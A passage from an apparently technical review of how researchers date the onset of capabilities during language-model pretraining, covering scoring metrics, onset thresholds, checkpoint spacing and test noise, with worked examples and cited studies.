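The check assumes that mistakes are independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not. If a model tends to get either all the tokens of an answer right or most of them wrong, exact match is higher than p^L, and in the extreme case it equals p. If mistakes cluster this way, the ten-token onset in the example run could fall anywhere between step 1,000 and step 13,900.

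Differences in answer length can also reverse the order in which capabilities seem to appear. Suppose one capability follows the example run and needs 20-token answers, while another follows the same curve 10,000 steps later and needs only one token. Their per-token accuracy passes 50% at steps 1,000 and 11,000. Under exact match, the first capability doesn't pass 50% until step 28,400, while the second still passes it at step 11,000.

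### Replies to the argument

Wei, who was lead author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be weak evidence of whether the model can add. Wei considered a smooth score valuable if it helps predict when exact match will rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that it did.

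This reply concerns which onset matters and does not affect the mathematics of p^L. If a user needs all ten tokens to be right, step 13,900 is the correct date for the example run. But that is when the model becomes useful, and an investigator who looks for the cause in the training data just before that step will be looking in the wrong place.

Partial credit can also mislead. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, point out that token edit distance ignores the structure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 21, both 22 and 11 are one digit off and get the same score, although 22 is much closer in value. A smooth rise in such a score does not necessarily mean steady progress towards being able to add.

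Log-probability can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens starts by giving every token equal probability and then learns only that sums end in a digit. The probability of the right digit rises from 1/50,257 to 1/10, so its log-probability improves by 8.5 nats before the model has learned any arithmetic. This can make dates based on log-probability very early. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), these dates came 3 to 15 times earlier than dates based on accuracy, typically when accuracy was still between 0% and 15%.

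Other replies cite jumps that remain under a continuous score. Wei's example is writing English in phonetic symbols, where the loss on the correct answer has a large kink as models grow. There is only one point per model size, so the curve between the points is unknown. Checkpoints from individual training runs provide a better test.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 25% until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2, then climbed. The climb began at the same loss in all three models, and the same pattern appeared on C-Eval, a Chinese exam set, and on two sets of mathematics problems.

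They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only from values worse than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. A model can make this kind of improvement without any knowledge, just by becoming less confident. For example, a model that puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02, and it can get down to 0.75 by giving all four options equal probability.

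Pass/fail marking therefore does not explain the flat stretch in these runs. But a gradual climb follows it, so the result is evidence of a late onset but gives little support for an abrupt one. The graphs also have training loss on the horizontal axis. Loss falls more slowly as a run goes on, so the same width of graph covers more training later in the run.

What the models learned at a loss of 2.2 is less clear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links jumps on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions matters more, because their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format. The mathematics problems, which are not multiple-choice, also favour Du and colleagues' explanation, although they did not rescore those problems with a continuous measure.

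In their own experiment on the format, Zhao and colleagues took a model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of web news and 10% MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with different random numbers. Some of the models scored near 0% because they did not produce valid answers, while the others scored 25% or more. The log-probability of the right answers also fell into separate clusters, but the loss on the training text did not. In some of their other mixtures, clusters were visible in log-probability but not in accuracy.

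These were finished models, but the result suggests that averaging over training runs can hide sudden jumps. If ten runs each go from 0 to 1 in a single step, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their average rises gradually over 9,000 steps. A continuous score would not reveal the jumps in that average, so researchers need to plot each run separately.

Several other studies have found rapid changes under continuous scores within single runs. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters and several other measures shifted in the same part of training, while the training loss stayed smooth. Some of those measures describe the same generated words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of right and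 wrong answers and still saw models switch between shallow and general answers. Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token jump. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

### Comparing scores on the same checkpoints

Computing a second score at the same checkpoints is the direct way to find out whether the first score created a jump. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, did this for grammar. They trained small models for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Their test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

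Their main finding concerns phrases that appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy on pairs with such phrases reached 80% before accuracy on the other pairs did, usually by 100 to 900 steps. To check that pass/fail marking had not produced the late rise, they also computed the margin

m = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence).

Accuracy is the share of pairs whose margin m is above zero. The table gives the average margin for three kinds of grammar, with accuracy in brackets.

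| Step | "This sketch" or "this sketches" | "Paula references" or "Paula reference" | "There is soon to be" or "there is willing to be" | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.87 (21%) | −0.05 (54%) | 1.20 (59%) | 7.59 |
| 200 | −2.34 (17%) | −0.26 (51%) | 1.73 (64%) | 6.78 |
| 300 | −1.61 (28%) | 0.21 (57%) | 0.99 (52%) | 6.12 |
| 400 | −0.82 (44%) | 0.60 (64%) | 1.21 (54%) | 5.59 |
| 500 | 0.23 (70%) | 1.16 (70%) | 1.65 (60%) | 5.44 |
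| 600 | 0.57 (72%) | 1.89 (82%) | 1.77 (60%) | 4.91 |
| 2,000 | 3.12 (90%) | 2.63 (90%) | 4.03 (82%) | 4.00 |

The margin and the accuracy rise over the same stretch of training, so pass/fail marking did not create the improvement, though it did exaggerate it slightly. In the "this sketch" column, accuracy rose 16 points between steps 300 and 400 and 26 points between steps 400 and 500, while the margin rose 0.79 and then 1.05. The training loss does not show when each kind of grammar improved.

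The table also shows why an average margin cannot replace accuracy. At step 500, the model had an average margin of 1.16 and 70% accuracy on "Paula references". At step 100, its average margin on the "there is" sentences was slightly higher, but its accuracy was only 59%. A few pairs with very large margins can raise the average even when the model gets many others wrong.

Muckatira and colleagues chose kinds of grammar with a measurable change in the first 2,000 steps. They dropped those the models learned almost at once and those that never reached 80%. Their results therefore don't show how often the two scores agree in general.

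Aoyama and colleagues made a similar comparison for induction heads, following four scores in a model with 125 million parameters. Two measure the heads: the prefix-matching score, and how much the best head's output directly favours the right next token. The other two measure the whole model's predictions: how often the right token comes first, and its average rank among all 50,257 in the vocabulary.

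All four scores changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy seemed to rise slightly after the others. Accuracy counts only the cases where the right token ranks first, so that token can climb from last place to second, greatly improving its average rank, without raising accuracy. Here the choice of score moved the date a little, but the change remained abrupt. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how much one can conclude about the order. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts the onset near 21 million tokens for this model's batch size and context length, and their checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart at that point in training.

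### Letters, answer texts and other formats

How a test asks its questions can change the measured onset as much as how researchers mark the answers. A multiple-choice test that asks for a letter requires the model to match its answer to a label, which a cloze test avoids by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts.

Suppose the share of four-option questions a model knows follows the example run, the model guesses the rest, and it cannot use letters until step 20,000, when it suddenly learns to. Its answer-text score passes 62.5%, halfway from chance to perfect, at step 1,000. Its letter score stays at 25% until step 20,000 and then jumps to 96%. The jump is real, but it marks when the model learned to use letters. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score based on the probabilities of the letters does not solve this problem, because that score would jump as well.

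Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training*, measured how strongly training data affects scores in the two formats. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model short extra training runs and tested it on medical questions. Adding exam-style questions and answers based on unrelated Wikipedia articles greatly improved its scores when it had to produce a letter or write out an answer, but did not visibly change its answer-text score. Removing the exam-style questions from a set of rewritten web pages lowered the letter and written-answer scores, again with little effect on the answer-text score. They ran most of these comparisons only once, but the differences were large. If a developer adds exam-style data halfway through a run, medical knowledge could therefore seem to appear at that point.

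Projects that need a signal early in training have largely moved to scoring answer texts instead of answer letters. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual collection of training text, uses this format because letter scores are random early in training. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) gives a similar reason for the same choice. For questions with written answers, *FineWeb2* replaces exact match with a score based on the words shared by the model's answer and the correct one, which is less sensitive to small differences in wording.

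They also selected test tasks on which scores rose steadily during training, stood out from noise, were better than chance, and ranked the models under comparison consistently. These conditions suit their purpose of comparing sets of training data using short runs. The same conditions would bias a study of when capabilities appear, because they exclude tasks on which models stay at chance for a long time or get worse for a while.

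The best protocol for testing a model changes during training. *No Second Run* (2026) documents the training of a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers tested its checkpoints under several protocols. A protocol specifies whether researchers compare probabilities or have the model write an answer, how many worked examples the prompt contains, what form the final answer must take, and how the software matches it to the correct one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one protocol gave the model the start of a function to complete, while others described the task in words, with or without the function's first line. The protocol with the highest score changed from checkpoint to checkpoint.

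The usual precaution is to hold the protocol fixed, which makes checkpoints comparable but doesn't ensure that the test suits them all equally well. The developers therefore took the highest score under any protocol at each checkpoint. This rule sets the onset at the earliest date that any of the protocols would give. It suits someone who wants to know what a model could do by a given point, for instance to rule out a dangerous capability.

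Using the highest score across protocols can distort the shape of a curve. Different parts of the curve can come from different protocols, so a bend may only mark the point where one protocol's score overtook another's. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upwards. If five protocols have the same true score and independent errors, the highest is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too high. The bias is smaller in practice because the protocols share the same questions, but it grows with the number of protocols, so researchers should use the same set at every checkpoint.

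The developers of the same model also briefly fine-tuned checkpoints on about 6 billion tokens of worked answers before testing them. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average score without fine-tuning stayed near 61%, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3% to 66.8%. The two averages cover different tests, and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so the 1.5-point rise is at best suggestive evidence that a plateau under ordinary prompts can hide continued learning.

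### Matching the score to the question

Which score to use depends on what the date is for.

| Question | Suitable score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When could people rely on the model for this task? | Exact match, with answers of realistic length | Long answers give late dates |
| When did the model begin to improve? | Log-probability of the right answer | It may only have learned what answers look like |
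| When did it start to favour right answers over plausible wrong ones? | Margin between them, together with accuracy | A few large margins can dominate the average |
| Which of two capabilities came first? | Per-token score, or answers of equal length | The tests may also differ in format |
| Did it know the answers before it could handle the exam format? | Answer-text and letter scores side by side | The wording of the options affects their probability |
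| Could it do the task in any way by this checkpoint? | Highest score under a fixed set of protocols | Noise pushes the result upwards |

A claim that a capability appeared abruptly needs support from more than one score. If exact match jumps while the margin rises steadily, the evidence for a sudden change in the model is weak. If both jump between the same two checkpoints, pass/fail marking is probably not the cause, but the checkpoint spacing or the test format could still be. Zhao, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends further checks: separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that move before the visible jump.

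Researchers rarely have to choose one score before they run the tests. If they save the model's output and the probability of every token in the right answer and in a few plausible wrong ones, they can compute exact match, edit distance, log-probability and margins later. They need to load the checkpoints and test again only if they change the prompt.

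## Setting the level that counts as onset

To get a date from a learning curve, researchers need a rule, such as taking the first checkpoint with at least 50% accuracy. On the example run with ten-token answers, commonly used rules give dates from about step 3,000 to step 94,400. The choice of rule can also change which of two capabilities seems to appear first, or whether an internal change seems to come before or after the capability it is supposed to predict.

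### Four rules and what they assume

In the table, A(t) is the score at step t, c is the score a model would get by guessing, and A_best is the highest score in the run. The last column applies each rule to exact match on ten-token answers in the example run, assuming training ends at step 143,000.

| Rule | Onset | Date in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | First t with A(t) ≥ θ | 3,900, 13,900 or 94,400, for θ = 10%, 50% or 90% |
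| Share of the distance from chance to the best score | First t with A(t) ≥ c + α(A_best − c) | 12,600, for α = 50% |
| First bend | x₁ in the fitted lines A ≈ a + b₁x + b₂ max(0, x − x₁) + b₃ max(0, x − x₂), where x is the step number or its logarithm | About 3,000, on a logarithmic axis |
| Midpoint of a sigmoid | t₀ in the fitted curve A(t) ≈ l + (u − l) / (1 + (t₀/t)^k) | About 13,000 |

Researchers who use a fixed level assume that the same score means the same thing for every task and model. They choose very different levels, sometimes within one paper. For example, *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) requires 100% accuracy on ten tests in a row in one experiment, but a single score of 90% in another. The difficulty of reaching 100% also depends on the number of questions. At step 99,000 of the example run, the model gets 99% of single tokens right, which gives it a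 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions and almost no chance on 1,000.

Baherwani and colleagues test one example at a time and ask when the right token becomes the most probable, so they don't have to choose a level. The probability needed depends on the competing tokens. A probability of 0.3 is enough if every other token has less, but 0.45 is too low if another token has 0.5.

Setting the onset level as a share of the range from chance to the best score makes tasks with different guessing rates easier to compare. This assumes that the best score in the run is a fair measure of what the model could learn. When guessing scores close to zero, as it does under exact match, the onset level is roughly a share of the best score.

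Using the first bend in the curve as the onset doesn't require choosing a level, but it assumes that the curve has a flat stretch, a rise and a plateau. Aoyama and colleagues used the bend to distinguish when induction heads start forming from how quickly they form. When they reduced the share of training text with repeated word pairs, the heads formed more slowly, but the bend did not move significantly. A fixed level would have made the slower rise look like a later onset.

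Fitting lines can give the wrong onset if few checkpoints fall on the flat stretch. In the example run, exact match stays below 2% for only about the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. With evenly spaced checkpoints and a linear step axis, the best-fitting lines could well put the first bend where the rise slows instead of where it starts.

Fitting a sigmoid assumes the curve is symmetrical, usually on a logarithmic step axis. The example run's single-token curve fits perfectly, with t₀ = 1,000, but the curve for exact match on ten tokens is asymmetrical. Going from 10% to 50% takes 3.6 times as many steps, and going from 50% to 90% takes 6.8 times as many again. The fitted midpoint therefore depends partly on which part of the curve the checkpoints cover.

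### When language models learn words

Psychologists often define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this idea to training runs. They trained GPT-2, BERT and two models of an older, recurrent design for a million steps each. They tested 208 checkpoints, spaced 100 steps apart at the start and 10,000 at the end.

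Their test covered 611 words from a standard checklist of children's early vocabulary. For each word, they took up to 512 passages containing it and calculated the model's average surprisal, −log₂ P(word). This is the word's log-probability with the sign reversed, measured in bits. They fitted a sigmoid to each word's surprisal curve and dated the word to the step at which the fitted curve reached

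cutoff = (chance surprisal + lowest surprisal in the run) / 2.

Chang and Bergen considered using the sigmoid's midpoint, but found that it could give absurd dates. In one model, chance surprisal for the word "for" was 14.9 bits and the lowest observed value was 4.4. The best-fitting sigmoid started at 156,753.5 bits, and all the observed values lay on its lower end, so its midpoint fell at 10^−9.6 steps, a tiny fraction of the first step.

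The cutoff between chance and the lowest surprisal avoids this problem, but it can be easy to pass. The cutoff for the word "for" was 9.65 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. If a word makes up 1% of a text, a model that predicts words only from their overall frequency gives it a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Such a model would count as having learned the word even though its predictions ignore the rest of the sentence. Chang and Bergen found that all four models went through an early phase in which their predictions approached plain word frequencies. This may partly explain why word frequency accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in the models' dates, compared with 1% in children's.

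They also tried cutoffs at every 10% of the distance from chance to the lowest surprisal. Nearly all the factors that predicted a word's date, such as its frequency and length, still affected it in the same direction. This supports their conclusions about which kinds of words are learned earlier, but the dates still depend on the cutoff.

In *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) object that this test covers only places where the word occurs. A model could do well on it while giving the word high probability where it doesn't belong. They trained small GPT-2 models on three collections of text and tracked nine measures of word knowledge. The measures used contexts where the word occurs, contexts where it does not, or both. Their standard of comparison was real text, the model's own predictions or those of a much larger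 model.

A cutoff works only if a measure moves in roughly one direction, and several of the nine did not. Ficarra and colleagues therefore dated a word to the point after which its measure, σ, stopped changing much:

onset = the earliest t such that |σ(s) − σ(s′)| < ε for all s and s′ from t to the end of the run.

They set the tolerance ε to 0.07. This rule gives late dates because it marks the end of learning. With the same tolerance, it dates exact match on ten tokens in the example run to about step 67,000.

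The choice of measure greatly changed the dates. Of eight sample words that Ficarra and colleagues show for one model, "the" came first when judged by surprisal in contexts where the word occurs and last when judged by surprisal in contexts where it does not. For the models trained on the largest text collection, word frequency explained 61% of the variation in dates with the first measure and 6% with the second. Most pairs of measures gave dates that were weakly or negatively correlated.

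Changing the tolerance mattered less. Dates under different tolerances were highly correlated, with a few exceptions at extreme values. But stricter tolerances left more words without a date, up to half the words in models trained on the smallest collection. No measure gave dates that correlated strongly with children's; the correlations never exceeded 0.31 in either direction.

### When the level decides which came first

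If two learning curves cross, the order in which the two capabilities appear depends on the level that counts as onset. Suppose one capability is exact match on ten tokens in the example run, and the other stays at zero until step 10,000 and then climbs in a straight line to 100% at step 20,000.

| Level | Example run | Straight-line capability | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,900 | 11,000 | Example run |
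| 50% | 13,900 | 15,000 | Example run |
| 90% | 94,400 | 19,000 | Straight-line capability |

The curves cross at about 53%, so raising the level from 50% to 55% reverses the order. Both orders are correct, because the example run's capability starts earlier and the other becomes reliable earlier.

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, found a similar reversal when comparing ways to train a model. Their method alternates ordinary training with rounds of practice. In each round, the model continues a sentence and also learns from a trained teacher model's continuation of the same sentence. A reward favours text more advanced than expected at that point in training. For comparison, they trained other models with the teacher's continuations but without the models' own attempts.

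They dated words by surprisal, as Chang and Bergen did, but used ten cutoffs from 50% to 95% of the way to the best value. These are the average dates, converted to training steps, for words from the children's checklist in models trained on books.

| Training method | 50% cutoff | Average over the ten cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 1,000 | 1,820 |
| With the teacher's continuations | 460 | 930 |
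| With the teacher's continuations and the model's own attempts | 290 | 1,290 |

The full method was the fastest at the 50% cutoff, but averaged over all ten cutoffs it was slower than the method without the model's own attempts. These differences were much larger than the standard errors across five random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain them. In the other three comparisons, which used different words or training text, the full method stayed ahead both at the 50% cutoff and on average. Its advantage over ordinary training came mostly early in learning and had largely disappeared by the 95% cutoff.

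### Levels relative to a run's own best score

Rules based on a run's best score have a drawback that fixed levels do not. Their dates can change because of what happens later in training. In the example run with ten-token answers, half of the best score gives these onsets:

| Training stops at step | Best score | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39% | 5,600 |
| 20,000 | 61% | 8,000 |
| 143,000 | 93% | 12,600 |

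The first 10,000 steps are identical in all three cases, yet the measured onset is later when training runs longer. Researchers also cannot apply the rule during a run, because they don't yet know the best score. They therefore cannot use it to raise an alarm when a capability appears.

A single unusual score can also move the date a long way. Howe committed in advance to dating copying ability in Pythia models to when each run reached 50% of its own maximum, but an outlier late in training made this rule fail for one set of checkpoints. Suppose, for example, that a model's advantage on repeated text normally levels off at 10 nats, which puts the threshold at 5. One late checkpoint with a score of 25 raises the threshold to 12.5. No other checkpoint reaches that, so the measured onset moves to the outlier.

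The same kind of rule had already failed in Howe's experiments on grokking, in which small networks begin to generalize long after memorizing their training examples. Howe then switched to fixed criteria throughout. The criterion for copying was the 2-nat threshold used for the Pythia and OLMo intervals. An outlier above 2 nats can still produce a false onset, but an outlier late in training can no longer change the date of an earlier success.

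A relative rule can also assign a date to something the model never learned. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, dated a million examples, each a single token in one context. They looked at 122 examples that had some of the earliest dates and whose last few words formed very unlikely sequences. In 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%. Most reached their lowest surprisal in the first 1,000 steps and then got worse. The rule dates an example at half its largest improvement, however small that is, so these examples had early dates although the models had barely learned them.

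Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they ranked tasks by onset. The models' rankings agreed much less when the researchers defined onset as reaching a share of each model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy. They suggest that a weak model can reach this threshold early without being able to do the task. For example, if a model's best score is 4%, a threshold of half its best score is only 2%.

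The fixed level may also make the models look more alike than they are. Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last. Tasks too hard for every model therefore raise the correlation between rankings, although they provide no information about the order of learning.

A fixed level has to be clearly above chance. Otherwise it too counts models that cannot do the task, as some of the dates in the next study may show.

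### Whether an internal change comes first

The level matters especially when researchers claim that something inside a model changes before a capability appears. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa tested such a claim on models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. The models learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, judging whether a count is odd or even, adding, modular arithmetic (finding remainders), sorting and multiplying. Each task had three levels of difficulty, making 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size.

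Billa saved 206 checkpoints for each of the three smallest models and 256 for each of the next two. The largest model had only 117, because training stopped at step 18,000. Checkpoints came every 100 steps up to step 10,000 and less often after that. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 questions for each task and difficulty level. Billa defined onset as the first step at which accuracy reached at least 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row.

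By this rule, the models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations, the earliest at step 100 and the latest at step 56,000. The table shows some of the medium-difficulty results.

| Task | Smallest model | 7.4 million parameters | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Judging whether six binary digits contain an odd or even count | 900 | 3,700 | 900 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
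| Multiplying a one-digit by a two-digit number | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

On the odd-or-even task, a model that guesses gets half the questions right, so it reaches the 50% mark about half the time. Comparing two-digit numbers has almost the same problem, because a model that always answers "less" is right about 49% of the time. For these tasks, the dates may show only when the models began to give valid answers. A threshold halfway between chance and a perfect score would be about 75%. The problem does not affect addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication in the same way, and Billa's main conclusions concern those three, which the models took longest to learn.

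Billa also dated each capability by log-probability, using the halfway point between its starting and final values. These dates came well before the models could do the tasks, so Billa preferred accuracy, reasoning that a model with 50% accuracy can do the task more often than not.

The internal measure, RankMe, estimates how many independent directions a model's internal activations use. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of the activations (their spread along each direction), divided by their total so that they add up to 1, then

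RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ).

RankMe equals 10 if the activations spread evenly over ten directions, and 1 if they all lie along one. During the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task and then recovered. Billa counted the drop as a precursor if its lowest point came before the capability's onset.

The next table shows how often it did so for the three hard tasks. In the middle columns, onset is the point where log-probability has moved a given fraction of the way from its starting value to its final value. The typical accuracy at that point is in brackets.

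| Parameters | 25% of the way (0–10%) | 50% (0–15%) | 75% (30–65%) | 90% (50–90%) | Onset by 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

The internal change happens at the same step in every column. Only the definition of onset differs, and that changes the result from "never comes first" to "always comes first". Billa checked other accuracy levels, from 30% to 70%, and reports that the internal change came first at all of them. But that range leaves out the early part of learning, where the result changes.

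Accuracy may well be the right basis for dating when a model can do these tasks. Even then, the internal change coming first is weak evidence that it helps produce the capability. The drop in RankMe ends by about step 1,000, so it precedes anything the models learn later. Among the hard tasks, the level to which RankMe fell did not predict which capability would appear first.

The length of a reported warning also depends on the accuracy level that counts as onset. Billa found that Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% on a logical deduction task up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe had recovered by step 1,000, which Billa reports was about 49,000 steps before the capability appeared. That figure matches an onset at step 50,000, when accuracy was only 24%. Using the 50% level from the small models would make the gap about 142,000 steps.

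### Reporting a range of dates

Since no single level suits every purpose, researchers can report the dates for several. For ten-token answers in the example run, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a report could look like this:

| Level | Last checkpoint below it | First checkpoint at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 13,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 94,000 | 95,000 |

Checkpoint spacing makes each date uncertain by 1,000 steps, but the choice of level moves it by about 90,000 steps, so saving more checkpoints would barely reduce the overall uncertainty about when this capability appeared. The first and last rows also give the rise time.

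The level hardly matters when the rise is fast. In Howe's Pythia measurements, nearly the whole rise in the induction score fell between two neighbouring checkpoints. Almost any level puts the onset in that gap, so closer checkpoints would help much more than a better rule for choosing the level.

The range of levels should run from just above chance to the level a user would need, and researchers should choose it before they see the curves. Anyone who claims that one capability came before another, or that an internal change came before either, can then check whether the order holds at every level. An average over levels, like the one Ma and colleagues used, depends less on any single cutoff, but it can hide the level at which the order reverses.

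## Handling test noise and capabilities that come and go

A model that can answer 40% of all questions of some kind might get 35 or 45 right on a test of 100 of them. If researchers date a capability to the first checkpoint that reaches a threshold, one lucky score can put the onset too early. Some models also actually lose capabilities and regain them during training. Such a capability has no single onset, and the date a study reports depends on which checkpoints the researchers tested.

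### How lucky scores make onsets early

Suppose a model's true accuracy is p and researchers test it on n randomly chosen questions. The typical error in the score, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true accuracy is 40% and the test has 100 questions, the standard error of its score is 4.9 percentage points. A threshold of 50% is then about two standard errors away, and the model has a 2.7% chance of reaching it by luck.

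The risk grows with the number of checkpoints. If accuracy stays at 40% for 50 checkpoints and researchers ask 100 fresh questions each time, the chance that at least one checkpoint reaches 50% is

1 − (1 − 0.027)^50 ≈ 75%.

With 1,000 questions per checkpoint, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the total risk across all 50 checkpoints is below one in a million.

Lucky and unlucky scores affect the date unequally. A lucky score at any checkpoint before the true onset ends the search and makes the date too early, while an unlucky score after the onset delays the date only until the next checkpoint that passes.

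Saving more checkpoints therefore makes this error worse. In the example run, exact match on ten-token answers passes 50% at about step 13,900. With 100 fresh questions per checkpoint and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, there is about an even chance that at least one checkpoint will score 50% or higher by step 13,000. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the chance is already even by about step 11,400. The interval around the date is ten times narrower, but it usually misses the true onset. Asking 1,000 questions at each of these closely spaced checkpoints moves the typical date later, to about step 13,400.

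Some published curves come from very small tests. Three of the tests in *ZGCM-1* had only 50 questions each, so a single question moved the score by two points. At that size, a model with a true accuracy of 40% has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 50%. The developers regard only the overall trend on these tests as informative and summarise it with averages over five checkpoints.

### Reusing the same questions

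The 75% figure assumes fresh questions for every checkpoint, but researchers usually reuse the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from which questions were sampled for the test. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and Wang also includes the effect of small changes between training steps. When every point on a training curve is measured on the same questions, the curve shows only prediction variance.

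If neighbouring checkpoints gave identical answers, all 50 would pass or fail together. The chance of a false onset would then be 2.7% instead of 75%, and for real tests it is somewhere in between. But an error shared by all the checkpoints persists from one to the next. In the example run, questions easy enough to add five points to every score would move the ten-token onset from step 13,900 to about step 12,000, and questions hard enough to subtract five points would move it to about step 16,200. The curve could look perfectly smooth in both cases.

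Reusing questions helps researchers tell whether a model improved between two checkpoints, because they can compare the answers question by question. Suppose the score on 100 questions rises from 40 to 50. If ten answers changed from wrong to right and none changed back, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 0.2% of the time. If 30 changed to right and 20 changed to wrong, it would do so about 20% of the time. Wang compared two training runs this way on 500 programming tasks. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

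Adding questions to a test cannot remove the fluctuations that come from the model itself. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. They also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting parameters or the order of their training data. Benchmarks that fluctuated more at the end of a single run also varied more between runs. A researcher with only one run can therefore use its last checkpoints to estimate how noisy a test is, though the noise may differ while a capability is still forming.

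Continuous scores were much less noisy. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores among different models by the fluctuation between checkpoints. For one set of mathematics problems, this ratio was about 2 with exact match and almost 90 with the length-adjusted log-probability of the right answer. A threshold on log-probability is therefore less likely to be crossed by chance, but it dates an earlier stage of learning than exact match does.

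### Requiring several successes in a row

A common remedy is to count a capability as present only when several checkpoints in a row pass. Howe required two in the runs that differed only in random seed, and Billa required three. The table shows the chance of a false onset for a model whose accuracy stays at 40%, with a 50% threshold and 100 new questions per checkpoint.

| Rule | 10 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints | 500 checkpoints |
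|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 24% | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Two passes in a row | 0.6% | 3% | 30% |
| Three passes in a row | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

These figures hold only if each checkpoint is tested on new questions. If the questions are the same each time and happen to be easy, a model that passes once by luck will probably pass again at the next checkpoint, so the rule gives less protection than the table suggests.

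The rule can also delay the measured onset. A model with a true accuracy of 55% passes a single test of 100 questions 87% of the time, but it passes three in a row only 65% of the time. Once a run is complete, researchers can date the capability to the first of the three passes. But someone monitoring a run as it happens has to wait two more checkpoints before raising an alarm, which is 2,000 steps when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, as in most of a Pythia run.

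Requiring three passes in a row can miss short-lived capabilities altogether. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a capability that lasts less than 2,000 steps can't be present at three consecutive checkpoints, and only one that lasts at least 3,000 steps is sure to be.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same checkpoint again on new questions. A second test cuts the risk of a false onset about as much as requiring two passes in a row, and it doesn't require the capability to last until the next checkpoint. It also reduces the chance that a model passes only because the first set of questions was easy. Researchers need enough questions for a second set, and they should choose that set before they see the first result.

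### Reversals in Olmo 3 and Apertus

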